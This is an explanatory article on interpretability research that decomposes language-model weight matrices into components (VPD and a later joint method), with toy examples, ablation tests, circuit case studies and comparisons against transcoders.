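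The case for latents is stronger in early layers and for specific combinations, such as word pairs, that no single neuron represents cleanly. But a latent might detect a pair that later layers never use as a unit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model represents such pairs. Their results also concern individual MLP layers. SAEs trained on an MLP layer's output contain latents that copy neurons too, but latents in the residual stream, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, combine the outputs of many layers, so they have no single layer of neurons to copy.

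## Weight components as rival units

Neurons and latents both divide up a model's activations. But activations are the results of each step, and the weights turn one set of activations into the next, so the units of computation may be parts of the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that together they form a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Removing that direction should change the network's output only on texts that use the fact.

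Their method learned components as large as the whole network and used gradients to choose the few that mattered on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead used small pieces of single weight matrices, and trained a second network to predict which pieces could be fully or partly removed without changing the output. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks.

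### Splitting a matrix into components

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this work to a small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder Δ, which training keeps small:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points along its direction v and outputs its direction u scaled by that amount, so the output always lies along u. A weight matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

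Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Component A reads the first coordinate and writes (2, 0), so its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 0). Component B reads the second coordinate and writes (1, 1), so its rows are (0, 1) and (0, 1). The two add up to W.

| Input | Output of W | Written by A | Written by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

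The first input needs only A, the second needs only B, and the third needs both. W could also be split by rows, but then the second input would need both components. VPD penalizes each component that an input needs, so splitting W into A and B would give a lower penalty on these inputs.

To decide what an input needs, a second network reads the model's activations and gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. VPD then multiplies the component by

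m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays intact. One with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or scaled down, and the model's output should stay the same. Training tests this with random values of r, and with values that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

### Removing components in the worst combination

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. With this test, a component can look like a good explanation even if it is not a separate part of what the weights do. Suppose we add two components, S and −S, to the example. S multiplies (3, 1) by half the sum of the input's coordinates, and −S cancels it, so the total is still W. On the input (1, 1), S alone gives the correct output of (3, 1), so it looks like a better explanation than A and B together because it is only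 one component. But S is made for one combination of inputs, like the "blue square" latent.

S is not all that matters on this input, because restoring other components changes the output. Restoring A gives (5, 1), and restoring −S gives (0, 0). Restoring half of A, half of B and half of −S gives (3, 1) again, because the changes cancel. A test that restores random amounts can therefore understate the problem, so VPD also searches for the worst amounts.

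The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should explain the output on both. S and A each work alone on their own inputs, but together they give the wrong answer on (1, 1).

However, the test can be too strict. Under superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. If 100 circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. Removing only the negative ones would raise it to about 0.5, even though the model wasn't using any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser reuse its choices across many texts. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

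VPD was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. It split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 components that the model uses. On average, the model needs 205 of them to process a token. The table shows how well the components reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of its training the model had completed when it predicted text as well as the components do.

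| What remains | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 12% is similar to the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary described earlier, but that dictionary replaced only one layer. The models are too different for a close comparison.

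VPD only partly meets its central requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still strongly affect the model's predictions. In a search for the worst combination, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, where 0 means the predictions are identical.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on this model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer or the parameters in those units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each layer. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, judging by its batch size and number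 of steps, while the transcoders trained on 500 million.

When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However, these transcoders had trained on undisturbed activations from the original model. When each transcoder instead received input containing the errors of earlier ones, transcoders of this kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. An accurate copy of a layer should work on both kinds of input, so this is better evidence for weight components than the first comparison, although VPD's training includes many kinds of partial removal, which helps it on this test.

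Weight components were about as interpretable as the latents of standard transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They measured this by showing an AI judge several texts that activated a unit and one that didn't, and asking it to pick out the odd one.

VPD also seemed to avoid the splitting seen in larger dictionaries. With eight times as many components available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra latents. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's components. This result is less convincing, because a match required a cosine above 0.5 and VPD's components often have no match that close even in a run of the same size.

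Tests with different random seeds make this clear. For each unit in one run, the researchers found the most similar unit in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
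| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole components | 0.28 |

The score for whole components is low partly because their similarity is the product of the similarities of their two directions, so two cosines of 0.5 give only 0.25. Still, standard transcoders were clearly more consistent across retraining runs. If retraining results count as evidence about latents, they also count against weight components.

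### A circuit for "her" and an edit by hand

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for a small set of components behind this prediction, once using simple removal of all other components and once using worst-case removal.

| | Found with simple removal | Found with worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
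| Probability of "her" under simple removal | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" under worst-case removal | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six components form two routes. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. Ablating one component of the first route in the full model changes the model's top answer to "his". The six components also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so this is a good circuit by the usual standards.

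But the circuit gives its answer a higher probability than the full model does, and it fails when some of the other components are added back. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it lacks the components that suppress competing answers. The larger circuit may include too much, because the worst-case search used only one prompt and could exploit noise specific to that prompt. The researchers explained only the main routes through this circuit's 150 components.

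On another prompt, "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 lowers this to 0.015. Under simple removal, the circuit's probability stays close to 1 without these components, which suggests that they don't matter. Under worst-case removal, it is 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. The faithfulness scores for circuits of latents and neurons in earlier sections all come from simple removal, so those circuits could have similar gaps.

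Researchers can also edit weight components directly. In the 2-by-2 example, changing what B writes from (1, 1) to (0, 3) changes the output for (0, 2) from (2, 2) to (0, 6) but leaves the output for (3, 0) unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a component that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its writing direction to promote "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

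The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit near emoticons but larger ones on other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the edit on both. They had picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised components. The experiment shows that researchers can use a component's role to plan a change to the model, but not that doing so is usually better than training.

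### Whether an attribution graph explains the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that attribution graphs, including their own, don't explain a model's computation. A graph shows how strongly one unit influenced another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

For example, suppose one neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), another computes ReLU(a + b), and a and b are both 1. Multiplying each input by the neuron's slope gives an attribution of 1 for both inputs in both neurons, so their graphs look the same. But if a falls to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 because it requires both inputs, while the second outputs 1 because either input is enough. Similarly, a graph with connections from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" doesn't show whether both are necessary.

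Slopes can also miss a strong influence. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and one component adds 10 to the score of the first, which gets 99.995% of the attention. The slope is so small that the component's estimated effect is about 0.05 percentage points, but removing the component would cut the first position's share to 50%.

The objection applies less directly to the transcoder graphs described earlier, where researchers can use a latent's threshold to calculate when it would fire. But that rule describes the transcoder's version of the model, so researchers still need interventions to test whether it holds in the original.

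For attention, VPD comes closer to providing the model's own rule. It splits the score between two tokens into terms of the form

reading at the later token × reading at the earlier token × a weight that depends on their distance

In one pair of components, the first responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the second to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", which helps it recognise phrases such as "it is". The pair can also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the researchers found examples of this mistake. Another pair makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating one of its components sharply reduced this behaviour in all of those heads, so the unit here seems to be larger than a single head.

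No comparable account of the MLP layers exists yet. Many components can feed the same neuron, whose output depends on their combined input. A preliminary measurement suggests that most strong interactions occur within small groups of components or involve a few components that interact with nearly all the others.

### Size, cost and whether there is one right answer

The model is tiny by current standards, but VPD requires a lot of compute even at this scale. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Applying VPD to a new model also requires tuning several training settings. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest limiting VPD to the components relevant to a particular set of texts, which could take much less compute.

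They also doubt that a network has only one true set of mechanisms. Neural networks can often implement the same function with many different weights, and there may also be many equally faithful ways to divide a network's weights into components. This would explain some of the differences between random seeds, and it would mean that a component could help describe the model's steps correctly without belonging to a unique list of units. Latents can be defended in the same way if they pass the causal tests.

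### Tying weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't show which of many possible decompositions the model uses. Their method learns latents and weight components together. Each latent switches one component on or off. The latents have to reconstruct the residual stream, and the active components have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. A researcher can then see what a component reads or writes and which weights it uses to do so.

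They compared it with VPD on one weight matrix from each of three models. The scores come from the same kind of odd-one-out test, where guessing would score 0.20.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for the same matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. Deleting selected components from the weights gave a similar result. In Qwen, the joint method's edits were 6.7 times as specific to the intended feature as random edits, while VPD's were 0.9 times as specific. These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet scale well, though some of the gap may arise because Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens and one matrix at a time, while its developers used far more data and decomposed the whole model together.

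The researchers view the transcoder as also a kind of weight decomposition, in which encoder directions read and decoder directions write, and its good results fit this view. But a transcoder's encoder direction also determines when the latent is active. The joint method separates reading from activation, so a component can read one direction but become active because of another.

Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the known circuit that predicts the recipient's name in sentences about Mary and John. They found components for repeated names that feed the attention head that signals which name to ignore. Deleting one pair of components from that head's weights largely removed its attention to the repeated name. Some components were too broad. For example, one was for any token after a name, but the circuit needs the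 token after one particular name.

The joint method drops VPD's strictest requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training doesn't test what happens when inactive ones are added back. A component like S, which gives the right output on one combination of inputs but isn't a separate part of the matrix, could therefore survive. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to the transcoder version, its scores generally got worse. But those scores measure how interpretable components are and how specific their effects are, and S could do well on both.
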